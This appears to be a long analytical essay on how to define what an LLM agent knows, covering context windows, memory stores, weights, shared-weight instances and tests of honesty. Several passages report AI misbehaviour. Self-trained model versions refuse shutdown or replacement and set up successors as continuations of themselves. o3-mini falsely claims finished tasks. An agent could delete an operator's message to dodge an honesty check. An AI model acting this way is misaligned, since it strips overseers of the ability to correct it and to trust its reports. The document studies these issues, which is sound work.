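| Added delay per lookup | Lookups affordable in the whole run | Repeated investigations out of 12, GPT-5 nano | Repeated investigations out of 12, GPT-5 mini |
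|---|---|---|---|
| none | 19 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8–9 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

If the agent includes the store and the checking program, then under the storage model it knew in every row which investigations it had already done. Under the procedure model, it knew this only when a lookup fitted the budget. The researchers chose that budget, and a simpler design that loaded the store's contents once per turn did nearly as well as the fastest checks, with 0.6 repeats compared with 0.4. Khan develops the storage software used in these tests.

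Retrieval is much less complete on longer histories. Omri and colleagues asked 300 questions about conversations of roughly 360,000 tokens each, with Qwen3 32B answering from whatever each memory system retrieved. With a plain keyword index over the original text, it answered 47.0 per cent correctly. With Mem0, which has a language model condense the conversation into short facts, it answered 32.0 per cent correctly, and with Letta, in which the model itself decides what to store and when to search, 27.7 per cent. Keyword search does well partly because exact matches help with many of the questions. The index still contained the original text, so under the storage model the agent's state includes everything the conversation established, even though the agent answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

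External memory can also help agents with practical work. Zhang and colleagues report that coding agents completed 64.6 per cent of tasks with memory that the researchers' own system had selected in advance, 59.6 per cent with the best system that searches memory during the task, and 44.4 per cent without memory.

### If everything within reach counts as known

The storage model sets no obvious limit on what counts as state. An agent with a browser can open a public web page about as easily as its own notes. If text is part of the local state whenever the agent can reach it, then the agent knows everything that follows from the contents of the web, and it learns of each new page as soon as somebody publishes it.

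Tools can also reach things that are not text, such as the server handling customers' traffic. If everything within reach of its tools counted as the agent's knowledge, an agent with a command that reports which server is in production would always know the answer, even if it never ran the command. It could never learn anything by checking, and an agent that deleted the live database without looking would have acted with the same knowledge as one that looked first.

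The procedure model excludes most of the web, because the agent would not find most pages within its budget. But it can also count too much as the agent's knowledge. Suppose an agent would run the command if asked which server is in production, but deletes a database without running it. If A is the procedure of asking the agent, then the agent knew which server was in production. To judge the deletion, we should use the procedure the agent follows before deleting something, which in this case doesn't include running the command.

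Halpern and colleagues make a related observation about network designers, who often say a machine stops resending a message once it knows the message has arrived. They usually mean that the machine has received an acknowledgement. It might have been able to infer the arrival earlier from other messages, but its program does not check for this.

### Guaranteed insertion and exclusive writing

The storage model can be limited to text that the scaffold inserts on every call. This excludes the web and unread files, but the inserted text is in the context window whenever the language model produces output, so the limited storage model differs from the environment model only between calls. The text also has to actually reach the window, which the ignored AGENTS.md files show is not guaranteed.

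Another way to limit the state is to include a file only if the agent alone can write to it. This fits Halpern and Moses's rule that a machine's complete history must determine its local state. A file that contains only what the model has written meets this rule, because every word was once in the model's output, but a web page does not, because its contents can change without anything happening to the agent.

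Exclusive write access is not quite enough to make a file part of the agent's state. Suppose the agent runs a backup and sends the results to a log file without displaying them. No other program can write to the file, but the backup produced its contents and the model has never received them. The rule must also require that the text has passed through the context window. Even then, it includes thousands of old notes that the agent would never find again, and it depends on an assurance that no other program can change the file.

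### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have debated a similar question about people. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) compares Inga, who remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, with Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. It argues that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

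They do not extend this to everything a person could look up. The Brains Blog's *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* quotes their four conditions: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information without difficulty, he automatically accepts what he finds, and the information is in the notebook because he accepted it at some point in the past.

These conditions exclude most of the web. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark excludes a book in one's home library, and also mobile access to Google, because people do not automatically accept what they find there. An agent's notes may also fail to meet the conditions. Khan and Lipizzi's agents saved facts throughout the conversation but searched for them only once, when the user asked, so they hardly consulted the store before acting. By contrast, the program that looked for duplicate alerts consulted its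 store before every investigation its budget allowed. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that a fast store makes information available, but that the scaffold has to ensure the agent uses it.

The requirement that Otto once accepted the information is the least secure of the four. Khan and Lipizzi note that Clark and Chalmers propose it only tentatively, and Clark's later list leaves it out. Without it, a false note that another program inserted into the file can count as part of the agent's memory, as long as the agent trusts its notes.

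Critics object that Otto at first believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the street after looking. Clark replies that Inga could equally be said to believe first that the address is in her memory. He argues that the extra step explains nothing in either case, because Otto uses the notebook as automatically as Inga uses her memory. This reply is less convincing for an agent that opens a file with a tool call. The log shows the request and its result as separate steps before the next output, and the request can fail or return the wrong file, so the extra step helps explain what the agent does. The reply works better when the scaffold inserts the notes without any action by the model.

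Clark also discusses objections from Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, who argue that marks in a notebook have meaning only by convention, whereas brain states have meaning in their own right. Even if this argument works for people, it can't separate an agent's notes from its context window, because both contain the same kind of text. Adams and Aizawa also argue that notebooks and brains work too differently for one science of the mind to cover both. Clark answers that processes inside the brain may differ from each other just as much.

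A more serious difficulty here is that Clark and Chalmers's conditions concern belief, which can be false. They describe a Twin Otto whose notebook wrongly puts the museum on 51st Street. Even if an agent's notes meet every condition, this shows only that they belong in its state. Whether the agent knows a claim in its notes still depends on whether the same notes could occur in a run where the claim is false. The conditions also use terms of degree, "rarely" and "without difficulty", whereas a file is either part of the local state or not. An agent that consults its notes before nine out of ten actions is a borderline case, and any cut-off would be arbitrary.

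### Working directories, running processes and databases

Tools can hold information that nobody has written down as a note. A command shell has a current folder, where its commands take effect. Suppose the agent moves to the folder with server B's files, and the scaffold later drops that command from the window. The agent then tells the shell to delete a subfolder called "cache". The shell's current folder determines which server's cache is deleted, but it does not affect the agent's choice to send the command. Under the environment model, the agent knows which cache it is about to delete only if something in the window still shows the folder, whereas under the storage model with the shell's state included, it knows either way.

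A running process can let an agent act correctly on a name it can't state. Suppose the agent starts a Python program and stores the production server's name in a variable called `prod`. Hundreds of calls later, after the name has left the context window, the agent sends the command `restart(prod)`. The command is the same in the A run and the matching B run, but the program restarts server A in the A run and server B in the B run.

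By Moses's principle about preconditions, a system that restarts a server only if it is the production server must know that it is the production server. The model and its context window are in the same state in both runs, so only the model and the Python program together know this. If the operator asks for the server's name, the model must first have the program print the variable that holds it. If the program has crashed by then, the name is lost, though it would normally have survived in a file.

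Databases usually have many users, so an entry can change between the agent's query and its action. If the agent reads that A is in production and an operator then changes the entry, the agent's context window still lists A. Checking again just before acting makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The agent knows the current entry only if nobody else can change it in the meantime, for example because the agent holds a lock on it.

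An investigator therefore needs to know exactly what a tool returned and when. Zhang and colleagues point out that a file's path does not identify what an agent read, because the file's contents can change. Their system stores every version of a file under a permanent identifier and records which versions the agent received. With this record, the investigator can restore the same files, change only the server's name, and see whether the agent's answer changes.

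## Weights as the state, and instances that share them

A notes file can contain "A" in one run and "B" in another. The weights can't differ like this in the server example, because every run uses the same model. They carry information about the world only if the run space also includes models trained differently. The weights also matter when several instances share them, because those instances have something in common before they process any input.

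### When every run has the same weights

Suppose the local state is the window text c, and we add the weights W to get (W, c). If W is the same at every point, two points agree on (W, c) exactly when they agree on c. The same points remain indistinguishable, so adding W changes no verdict about what the agent knows, including what it knows about its own knowledge.

An odd consequence is that if Paris is the capital of France in every run, then every agent knows this in every local state, even a network with random weights that outputs gibberish. To ask whether a model learned the fact in training, we need to include runs in which France has a different capital and the training data differs to match.

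### Two possible training sets

Suppose a company trains a model further on its own handbook, which always names the production server correctly. That server is A in some runs and B in others, and it never changes within a run. After training, an operator opens a new conversation and asks which server is in production. The context window contains only this question. The table shows three possible outcomes and what the agent knows in each when the server is A.

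| What training does with the name | Weights in A and B runs | Answers in A and B runs | Knows the server is A, state = text | Knows the server is A, state = weights and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns it | different | "A" and "B" | no | yes |
| It alters the weights but no output | different | the same | no | yes |
| A filter removes it before training | the same | the same | no | no |

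In the first case, the same question gets different answers, so the text leaves out too much to be the state. The difference must come from the weights.

We can construct the second case because swapping two units in a layer, together with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. Suppose that training on the B handbook happens to give the same weights as training on the A handbook, except that two such units are swapped. If the state includes the exact weights, the agent knows which server is in production, but its answers to questions could not show this. As with the log that the model can't read, we could not tell from the agent's behaviour that the state includes too much.

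A coarser definition avoids this. Let F be the function the weights compute, which gives the next-token probabilities for every possible text. F and the text c together form a sufficient state, since the probabilities are F(c). The agent knows the answer in the first case, because F differs between the two runs, but not in the second, where F is the same.

Even this definition can count an agent as knowing something that nobody could notice in its replies. One mention of the name in a huge training set might raise the probability of the answer "A" by one part in a million, and F would then differ between the runs.

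Training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. If these vary between runs, training on the B handbook might, with some order, produce the weights that the A handbook usually produces. An agent with those weights would not know the answer, although the weights could make A overwhelmingly probable. And if the company can move its customers to another server after training, the weights can indicate at most which server was in production when somebody wrote the handbook.

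### How much the weights can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure how much a model retains about a particular text x. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of such texts:

memorised bits = H(x | reference) − H(x | reference and trained model)

H is the length of the shortest description of x that someone could write with the help of those models. In practice, Morris and colleagues estimate it from probabilities, since a text with probability q takes about −log₂ q bits to describe. Suppose the reference model gives each server's name a probability of ½ at the end of a handbook sentence, so the name takes 1 bit to describe. If the trained model gives the right name a probability of 0.99, the name takes about 0.01 bits, so the trained model has memorised about 0.99 bits.

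The measure uses a reference model because a correct output does not prove memorisation. A model can calculate 2¹⁰⁰ without having seen that sum before. Unlike knowledge, this measure does not require the memorised content to be true. If the handbook contained a misprint, the model could memorise that just as well.

Morris and colleagues measured the maximum by training small models on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn, so any saving must come from memory. The amount memorised rose with dataset size, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Most of the detail in the exact weights therefore held no retrievable data, which is another reason to be wary of treating the exact weights as information the agent has.

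The paper gives the example of a modern model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which take up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, this model could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, or about a two-thousandth of the text. That is a long extrapolation, since the models trained on random sequences had at most 6.9 million parameters. But even the exact weights, at 32 gigabytes, are far too small to determine the training text. At around 4 bits per token, the text contains some 60 trillion bits of information, while the weights take up 256 billion. A vast number of possible training sets must therefore lead to the same weights, and the differences among those sets can't be recovered from the weights.

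Models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With more data, they memorised less about each passage and relied more on general patterns. Morris and colleagues therefore predict that nobody can reliably tell from most modern models alone whether an average passage was in their training data. An investigator who suspects that a model learned the server's name from a certain document would do better to look for the training records.

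A passage repeated in the training text can be an exception. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, found that models reproduce more of their training text word for word when they are larger, when the text occurred more often, and when the prompt contains more of what preceded it. A model might therefore fail to name the server when asked a short question, but complete the sentence correctly after a full page of the handbook. Under the procedure model, which counts only what the agent's own procedure would find, whether the server's name counts depends on which prompt we use.

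### When the text contradicts the weights

Suppose the model learned from training on the handbook that A is in production, but an operator's message in the context window now names B. What the agent knows depends on whether the weights or the message can be wrong.

If the handbook and the operator are always correct but the company sometimes switches servers, the agent knows that A was in production when the handbook was written and that B is in production now. If the company never switches servers and only the operator makes mistakes, the agent knows that the server is A, even if it defers to the operator and answers "B".

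If either can be wrong, the agent doesn't know which server is in production, but its state can still favour one. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to begin with, the handbook is right 95 per cent of the time, the operator is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability of A is then

(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 0.83

A model may not weigh the two sources this way. When Zhang and colleagues tested coding agents on the software library Torch, the agents did much worse with documentation for the wrong versions than with none. They evidently relied on the text in the window instead of better information that the weights could have supplied.

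### Common and distributed knowledge

Two instances of the same model, each with its own conversation, have local states (W, c₁) and (W, c₂). W may vary between runs, but both instances have the same weights at every point.

A fact p is *common knowledge* between the two instances if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. As with the shared notes file, we can test this by following chains of points. We start at the actual point, and at each step we can move to any point where at least one instance has the same local state as at the current point. That instance can differ from step to step. p is common knowledge exactly when it is true at every point we can reach this way.

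*Distributed knowledge* is what the instances would know if they pooled their information. They have distributed knowledge of p if p is true at every point where both instances have their current local states.

Suppose the weights W determine that p is true, as they determine which server is in production in the first training example. Each step in a chain keeps one instance's local state fixed. That state includes W, and the other instance has the same W, so W stays the same along the whole chain. This means p is true at the end of every chain and is therefore common knowledge, even if the two instances have exchanged no messages and read nothing.

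Other instances don't automatically know a fact that appears in only one conversation. Suppose the weights contain nothing about the servers, and an operator tells instance 1 that the server is A. Instance 2 could have the same weights and text if the server were B, so it doesn't know whether the server is A or B. It can find out if instance 1 tells it and such messages are always accurate.

| Where the information is | Instance 1 knows | Instance 2 knows | Distributed knowledge | Common knowledge |
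|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the shared weights | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| In a system prompt that both always share | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| In instance 1's conversation | yes | no | yes | no |
| Half in each conversation | no | no | yes | no |

The last row covers cases in which instance 1 has read that production runs on the server with the newer database, and instance 2 has read that A has the newer database. A scaffold can turn this distributed knowledge into ordinary knowledge by copying one conversation into the other. The shared system prompt works for the same reason as the shared weights, and so does a shared notes file if we count it as part of both instances' local states.

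Instance 2 can learn from a message that the server is A without this becoming common knowledge. Suppose that messages sometimes get lost and that each instance acknowledges every message it receives. In a run where exactly n messages arrive, the sender of the last one can't rule out that it got lost, and so can't rule out a run where only n − 1 arrive. Repeating this step n times leads to a run where no message arrives, which instance 2 can't distinguish from a run where the server is B. So it was never common knowledge that the server is A, however many acknowledgements got through. Halpern and Moses prove a general version of this result. Shared weights avoid the problem because the instances don't have to send them to each other.

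### An instance that cannot tell which model the other runs

The argument from shared weights holds only if both instances have the same weights at every point. Providers sometimes route requests between models, so an instance may have no guarantee of this.

Suppose that in some runs instance 2 uses an older model, trained before anyone wrote the handbook. In the actual run, the server is A and both instances happen to use the newer model, so both know that the server is A. But we can now construct a chain:

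1. Instance 1 can't distinguish the actual run from an A run in which instance 2 uses the older model.
2. In that run, instance 2 has learned nothing about the servers, so it can't distinguish the run from one in which the server is B.

The first step shows that instance 1 doesn't know that instance 2 knows the server is A. The second reaches a point where the server is B, so it isn't common knowledge that the server is A. Both instances know the server is A, but neither can rely on the other knowing it.

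The instances regain common knowledge if both system prompts state which model the two instances use and the statement is always true. They also regain it if every model in the run space has learned the correct name from the handbook, because the instances then don't need to know which model the other uses. A message from instance 2 saying that it uses the newer model is not enough if a model can be wrong about which model it is.

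An instance can also be wrong about which model it is. If its weights are part of its local state, it knows them by definition, but it can't read them as text and may give the wrong model name when asked. If two instances have to act on the fact that they share weights, it is safer for the scaffold to put that fact in the prompt.

### Copies as one forgetful player

In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) suggest using game theory to treat several instances of one model instead as a single player who forgets. When one copy acts on something it has read and a second copy then acts without having read it, the situation has the same structure as when one person knows something at the first decision and has forgotten it by the second. Vincent Conitzer, a co-author, has developed this idea in several papers.

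Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, apply the same description to safety tests, in which an agent acting in the real world doesn't know what it did in an earlier simulation, and to teams whose members share a goal but can rarely communicate.

The 2023 paper explains why lack of information does not fully describe the player's situation. Copies may need to randomise, whereas a single player with perfect recall never does. However little that player can observe, some fixed plan always does at least as well as randomising. In the paper's example, a company installs a recommendation system on many phones that can't contact one another during the day, and wants to learn which content people like. If every phone follows the same fixed rule, all the users see the same thing and the company learns little.

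We can work this out for two phones and two items, X and Y. Suppose the company gains 1 if the phones show different items and 0 otherwise. If both phones have the same weights and the same text, each shows X with the same probability p, and the expected gain is

2p(1 − p)

This is at most ½, at p = ½. The copies can't exceed this because their local states are identical. Two players with separate strategies could gain 1, because one could always show X and the other always Y. The single player could also gain 1 if the text on each phone identified it as phone 1 or phone 2, since one set of weights can follow the rule "phone 1 shows X, phone 2 shows Y".

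Copies also have trouble when they need to make the same choice. The 2024 paper describes a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter chooses a side before the whistle and again just before the kick, having forgotten the first choice. She can succeed only if the two choices match. If she always picks the same side, the goalkeeper can block it, and if she randomises each time, her choices often differ. The game has no Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player would gain by changing only their own. Two copies of a model would face the same problem if they had to choose a side separately. Putting the same secret random number in both prompts would solve it, but Tewolde and colleagues exclude this because it amounts to a form of memory.

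The single-player description fits a developer who has to choose one set of weights for every copy, provided the copies serve the same goal. If one instance negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller, their payoffs conflict, and it makes more sense to treat them as two players, even though they share weights. Treating copies with a common goal as one player doesn't make planning easier. Tewolde and colleagues prove one of their hardness results by translating the problem of finding a team's best joint strategy into the problem of a single forgetful player.

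The two approaches that gave the absent-minded driver different advice also apply to copies. One holds the driver's other choices fixed, which the 2023 paper links to *causal decision theory*, and the other lets them change with his present choice, which it links to *evidential decision theory*. The approaches agree whenever no run puts the player in the same information set twice, so numbering the copies removes this disagreement too. The best plan made in advance satisfies both approaches.

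Describing the instances as one player or as several doesn't change what an instance knows when it acts. Suppose instance 1 reads in a message that the server is A, and instance 2 later deletes server A's database without that knowledge. With one player, we would say that the player had known and forgotten, whereas with several, we would say that instance 2 never knew. Saying only that "the agent knew" leaves out which instance read the message and which one acted.

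### Who the knower is

Philosophers have debated the closely related question of whether the subject of a language model's apparent mental states, if there is one, is the model or something smaller. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the abstract model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin set out the four candidates he considers, each of which suggests a different local state.

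| Candidate | What it is | Natural choice of local state |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the function that the architecture and weights define | the weights |
| Physical instance | particular hardware that runs the model for a time | everything in that hardware's memory |
| Virtual instance | the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware | the weights and that conversation |
| Thread | a series of virtual instances that take over the conversation from one another | the conversation and whichever weights are in use |

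Chalmers rejects the model because it is abstract, does not change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. The model is also the wrong knower in the server example. Its weights are the same in A and B runs, so it doesn't know which server is in production, even while the operator's message is in the window. If the model instead knew whatever its instances have distributed knowledge of, it would know everything that any user has told any copy, although no copy could act on most of it.

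The physical instance has the opposite problem. A provider may process one message of a conversation in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip often serves many conversations at once. If the chip's memory were the agent's local state, that state would include what strangers typed in other conversations, and the agent would lose its own conversation when the provider moved it to another chip.

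Virtual instances and threads differ only when the model changes partway through a conversation. Chalmers prefers threads because a virtual instance would end at the switch while the conversation continues. The choice makes little difference in the server example, since the new model also receives the operator's message. The switch may lose anything that existed only in the old model's weights or hidden reasoning.

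Jonathan Birch rejects all four candidates. He argues that successive forward passes are connected only by the transcript and similar weights, which is too little for them to belong to one persisting subject. He calls the apparent character in the conversation a "persisting interlocutor illusion".

Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention provides a much richer connection. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions. Some of the information these links carry resembles an intention. When Claude had to rhyme a line with one ending in "grab it", researchers found a representation of "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the next line. The model then ended that line with "rabbit".

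Beckmann and Butlin use the same example to argue against threads. If the provider switched models halfway through the line, the new model would process the text from the beginning and might plan a different ending, such as "habit". They conclude that the conversation would contain two minds in succession. Moving the same model to another server doesn't have this effect, because the model rebuilds nearly the same activations from the transcript.

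That last point weakens their reply to Birch. If the same weights can rebuild the links from the transcript, then the transcript and the weights contain all the information that passes from one step to the next, as he said. Beckmann and Butlin have a better case if what matters is how the information is organised and used, since the transcript does not show a plan to write "rabbit" before the model writes the word. A change of model also does not always make the old cache unusable, since some models in the tests by Tao, Jin and Zhao could continue from another version's cache.

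We can judge what an agent knew without settling much of this. With fixed weights, we reach the same verdicts whether we treat the text or the cache as the state, so Birch and his critics can agree that the system's state at the final forward pass contained the server's name. They would disagree about whether the thing that knew the name then is the same thing that read the message an hour earlier.

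Beckmann and Butlin also consider a narrower candidate, the *persona*, a stable character with its own values and traits. A long conversation about a model's inner experience can draw it away from its usual assistant persona until it claims to be conscious. In a small experiment with Qwen3 32B, they altered the cache of such a conversation only at the positions of the model's own earlier replies, moving the stored values towards the assistant persona. Asked ten times who it was, the model always called itself a "ghost in the machine" with the original cache and a language model with the altered one. The visible text was the same in both conditions. If each persona were a separate knower, the new one would still have access to everything in the conversation, including what the model read under the old one. Beckmann and Butlin concede that an individual that begins with another's memories would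 be odd.

### Models trained to identify with different things

A model's view of what "I" refers to depends on its training. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B, to identify with one of five things: their weights, the running instance, their model family, their goal or their preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short dialogues that stated what the model is, what would make it a different individual and when it would end. The dialogues expressed no wishes or intentions.

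The researchers then gave each version hypothetical choices. When a maintainer proposed ending the thing a version identified with, that version refused more often than the untrained model. The increase was 52 percentage points for the running instance, 45 for the weights, 27 for the family, 24 for the preferences and 8 for the goal. Refusals mostly fell when the maintainer proposed ending something the version did not identify with.

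Other scenarios involved copies. The table gives average percentages over the five models.

| Trained to identify with | Says an identical deployment is itself | Accepts replacement by an identical deployment | Accepts replacement by an unrelated one | Approves a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (untrained) | under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Model family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
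| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |
| Running instance | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

Versions that could count a copy as themselves accepted being replaced by one, while versions that identified with the running instance rejected almost any replacement. When given the chance to configure a successor, untrained models set it up to follow the operator 96 per cent of the time. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so only 41 to 46 per cent of the time, and about as often trained the successor as a continuation of themselves.

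Hao and Ho conclude that a description of the self can produce self-protection and a preference for copying without any such goal. Approval for copying an unrelated deployment also rose, from 0 to between 13 and 29 per cent, so part of the increase in copying may have another cause. The baseline was the model without the extra training, so some of that rise could come from the training itself. The researchers trained each version only once, and every result is a choice in an imagined scenario, with no real servers or copies.

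The answers also reveal little about what these models know. Given the same scenario, a version trained to identify with its weights answers that an identical deployment is itself, while a version trained to identify with its running instance answers that it isn't. An instance can know that the two deployments share weights if its state rules out every run in which their weights differ. But whether sharing weights makes them one self depends on the definition of "self", which here came from the training data.

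## What each definition implies for judging honesty

People often ask what an agent knew to decide whether it lied. The local-state definition suggests that an agent is dishonest if it asserts p while knowing that p is false. By this test, an agent that tells the operator "the production server is B" is dishonest if its local state occurs only in runs where the production server is A.

The philosophers Turri, Benton and Holguín defend a similar view of human lying, the Knowledge Account. On the traditional view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, a liar must believe the statement to be false. Marsili, in *Lying*, supports the traditional view with a story about twins. Each owes a friend 15 liras, remembers putting 20 in a hidden pocket, and says he doesn't have the money. Pinocchio still has his 20 liras, but his twin has lost enough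 through a hole in his pocket to make the statement true. Under the Knowledge Account only Pinocchio has lied, although both acted on the same evidence with the same motive.

The local-state definition treats the twins alike but judges honesty no better. If both situations are in the run space and the twins have the same local state, neither knows that he has the money, so neither has lied. An agent that reads a correct summary from an unreliable summariser is in Pinocchio's position. It doesn't know that the server is A, so it can contradict its only evidence by answering "B" and still pass the simple test.

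Turri argues for the Knowledge Account from the rule that one should assert only what one knows, and treats lying as knowingly breaking that rule. Marsili points out that this yields a weaker condition, that the speaker knows he doesn't know p. An agent with a local state always knows what it doesn't know, so it meets this condition whenever it asserts something it doesn't know, even if it guesses right. The condition is too broad to define lying, but it is useful as a separate charge of *unsupported assertion*.

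### Deception without knowledge

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define deception in terms of belief and intention. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about φ if:

- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T has a false belief about φ, and
- S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. Roughly, it intends an outcome if it acts to bring about that outcome, so that it would be willing to act differently if the outcome were guaranteed.

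In their example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own type and chooses to defend or retreat. A second agent sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gains 2 if it isn't attacked, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the second agent attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak signaller therefore gains 2 by defending but only 1 by retreating. It defends with the intention of preventing an attack, since it would retreat and gain 3 if the second agent wouldn't attack in either case. It therefore deceives the second agent without making any statement, so the simple test doesn't apply.

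The example also separates knowledge from belief. The weak signaller has observed its type, so it knows it is weak. But it would defend whichever type it observed, so by the behavioural definition it has no belief about its type. This lack of belief is enough for deception, which requires only that the signaller not believe it is strong.

Other definitions don't require intention. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, calls a system deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs as a way of promoting some outcome other than the truth. *AI Deception* (2025), another survey, calls a system deceptive if its signals cause false beliefs and actions that benefit the system. A judge can apply either definition without deciding what the agent's local state is, though a single false answer wouldn't establish the systematic pattern that the 2023 definition requires.

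### Definitions of knowledge that require belief

Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models.

| Definition | When a model knows p |
|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model is confident of p and its consequences and of nothing that contradicts p |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model is confident of p, and it has a justification that people can at least partly interpret |
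| Knowledge as a basic notion | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" |
| Intellectual virtue | p is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth |
| Predictive accuracy | the model probably has true belief in p and its relevant consequences |

A model can meet one of these definitions of knowledge and fail another on the same answers. Llama 3 8B answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. Fierro and colleagues conclude that it fails the strict true-belief definition, because its answers contradict each other, but meets the justified and predictive ones. In their survey of 105 people, 54 per cent of philosophers said that current models do not know things and 11 per cent said that they do. Among computer scientists, 31 per cent said that they do not and 34 per cent said that they do.

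Most of these definitions require the model to believe p, but the local-state definition doesn't. If the operator's message is still in the window but the agent overlooks it and confidently answers "B", the simple test counts the agent as dishonest. If knowing that the server is A requires confidence that it is A, the agent has made a mistake rather than been dishonest.

### What a test based on information leaves out

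The simple test counts every arithmetic mistake as dishonest, whatever the agent's local state. An agent that writes 17 × 23 = 401 "knows" that this is false, because the product is 391 at every point of every run. We can avoid this by applying the test only to facts that vary between runs, but the agent that overlooks a message still fails it.

Algorithmic knowledge would help, since it counts only what the agent's own procedure computes. It would also exclude information that affects the model's output but that it can't report. Even so, a test for lying must establish whether the output was an assertion, since a line in a story isn't one. An agent can also mislead the operator using only true statements.

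Developers face the same choices when they define an honest model. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes one as generating text that is "truthful to the best of its own knowledge". This description leaves open whether the model's knowledge includes a file it hasn't read or a fact it can't recall.

### Four false answers

In each of these cases the server is A, and the agent tells the operator that it is B.

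- **Truncation:** The operator's message named A, but the scaffold has removed it and every later mention. No file contains the name.
- **Unread file:** No message named the server. A file in the agent's folder names it correctly in every run, but the agent has never opened it.
- **Training:** The company trained the model on a handbook that always names the server correctly. The window contains only the question. The run space includes runs where the server and the handbook's text are different.
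- **Deleted reasoning:** The agent works out in its hidden reasoning that the server is A, then answers "B". The provider deletes the reasoning when the next message arrives.

The table shows whether the agent is dishonest under the simple test at the moment it answers.

| Local state | Truncation | Unread file | Training | Deleted reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the window | no | no | no | yes |
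| Exact activations | no | no | yes | yes |
| Cache | only if traces of the message remain | no | yes | yes |
| Text plus all files within reach | no | yes | no | yes |
| Everything the model has read on the job | yes | no | no | yes |
| Weights alone | no | no | yes | no |

After truncation, the remaining text is the same as in a matching B run, and so is a fresh pass over that text. Evidence that the agent was dishonest can therefore come only from the complete history or from traces left in the cache.

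An unread file reverses the verdicts based on the history and on the files. The model never received the file's contents, so they aren't in its history. They are in its state only if being able to open the file is enough. Under the procedure model, the agent doesn't know the name in the file, because the procedure it followed before answering didn't include opening the file.

The verdicts on training assume that the two handbooks produce different weights, and different activations for this question.

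Models often fail to produce facts they have learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. It counted a fact as known only if the model usually answered all four questions about it, including two that reversed the relation. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without reasoning first. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the models encoded but could not recall directly.

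*Inside-Out* (2025) found a more extreme gap in open-weight models, where a model could rank the correct answer above the wrong ones every time yet fail to generate it in 1,000 attempts. If the weights are the state, the simple test can count such failures of recall as lies. A check used in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) could help an investigator. It supplies the first token of the correct answer and tests whether the model can complete it, with the first tokens of wrong answers as a control.

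The verdict on deleted reasoning depends on the assumptions that hidden text counts as part of the window and that the reasoning names A only in A runs. If the reasoning could have been wrong, it is evidence of what the agent believed. If the operator asks again after the deletion and the agent repeats "B", the verdicts are the same as for truncation, unless something else in the window, such as a tool result, determines the answer.

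An investigator who sees only the reply may be unable to tell a lie from an error. Halstead and Westover report that o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, claimed to have completed tasks beyond its abilities, and that its reasoning showed it meant to deceive. But reasoning text is not a complete record either (Anthropic, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, 2025).

### Forgetting as an excuse, and files nobody opened

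If the text in the window is the state, an agent can pass the simple test by deleting the evidence. The StateLM models, which remove passages from their own context, could delete the operator's message and then answer "B" without counting as dishonest. A developer could get the same result by choosing a scaffold that discards old messages.

An investigator can deal with this in two ways without treating the deleted text as something the agent still knows. The first is to judge the deletion itself, since the agent knew at that point that the server was A, and to ask who designed the scaffold to discard the message. The second is to fault the agent for making a claim it couldn't support. Its context window doesn't show which server is in production, so it could have answered that it no longer had the name.

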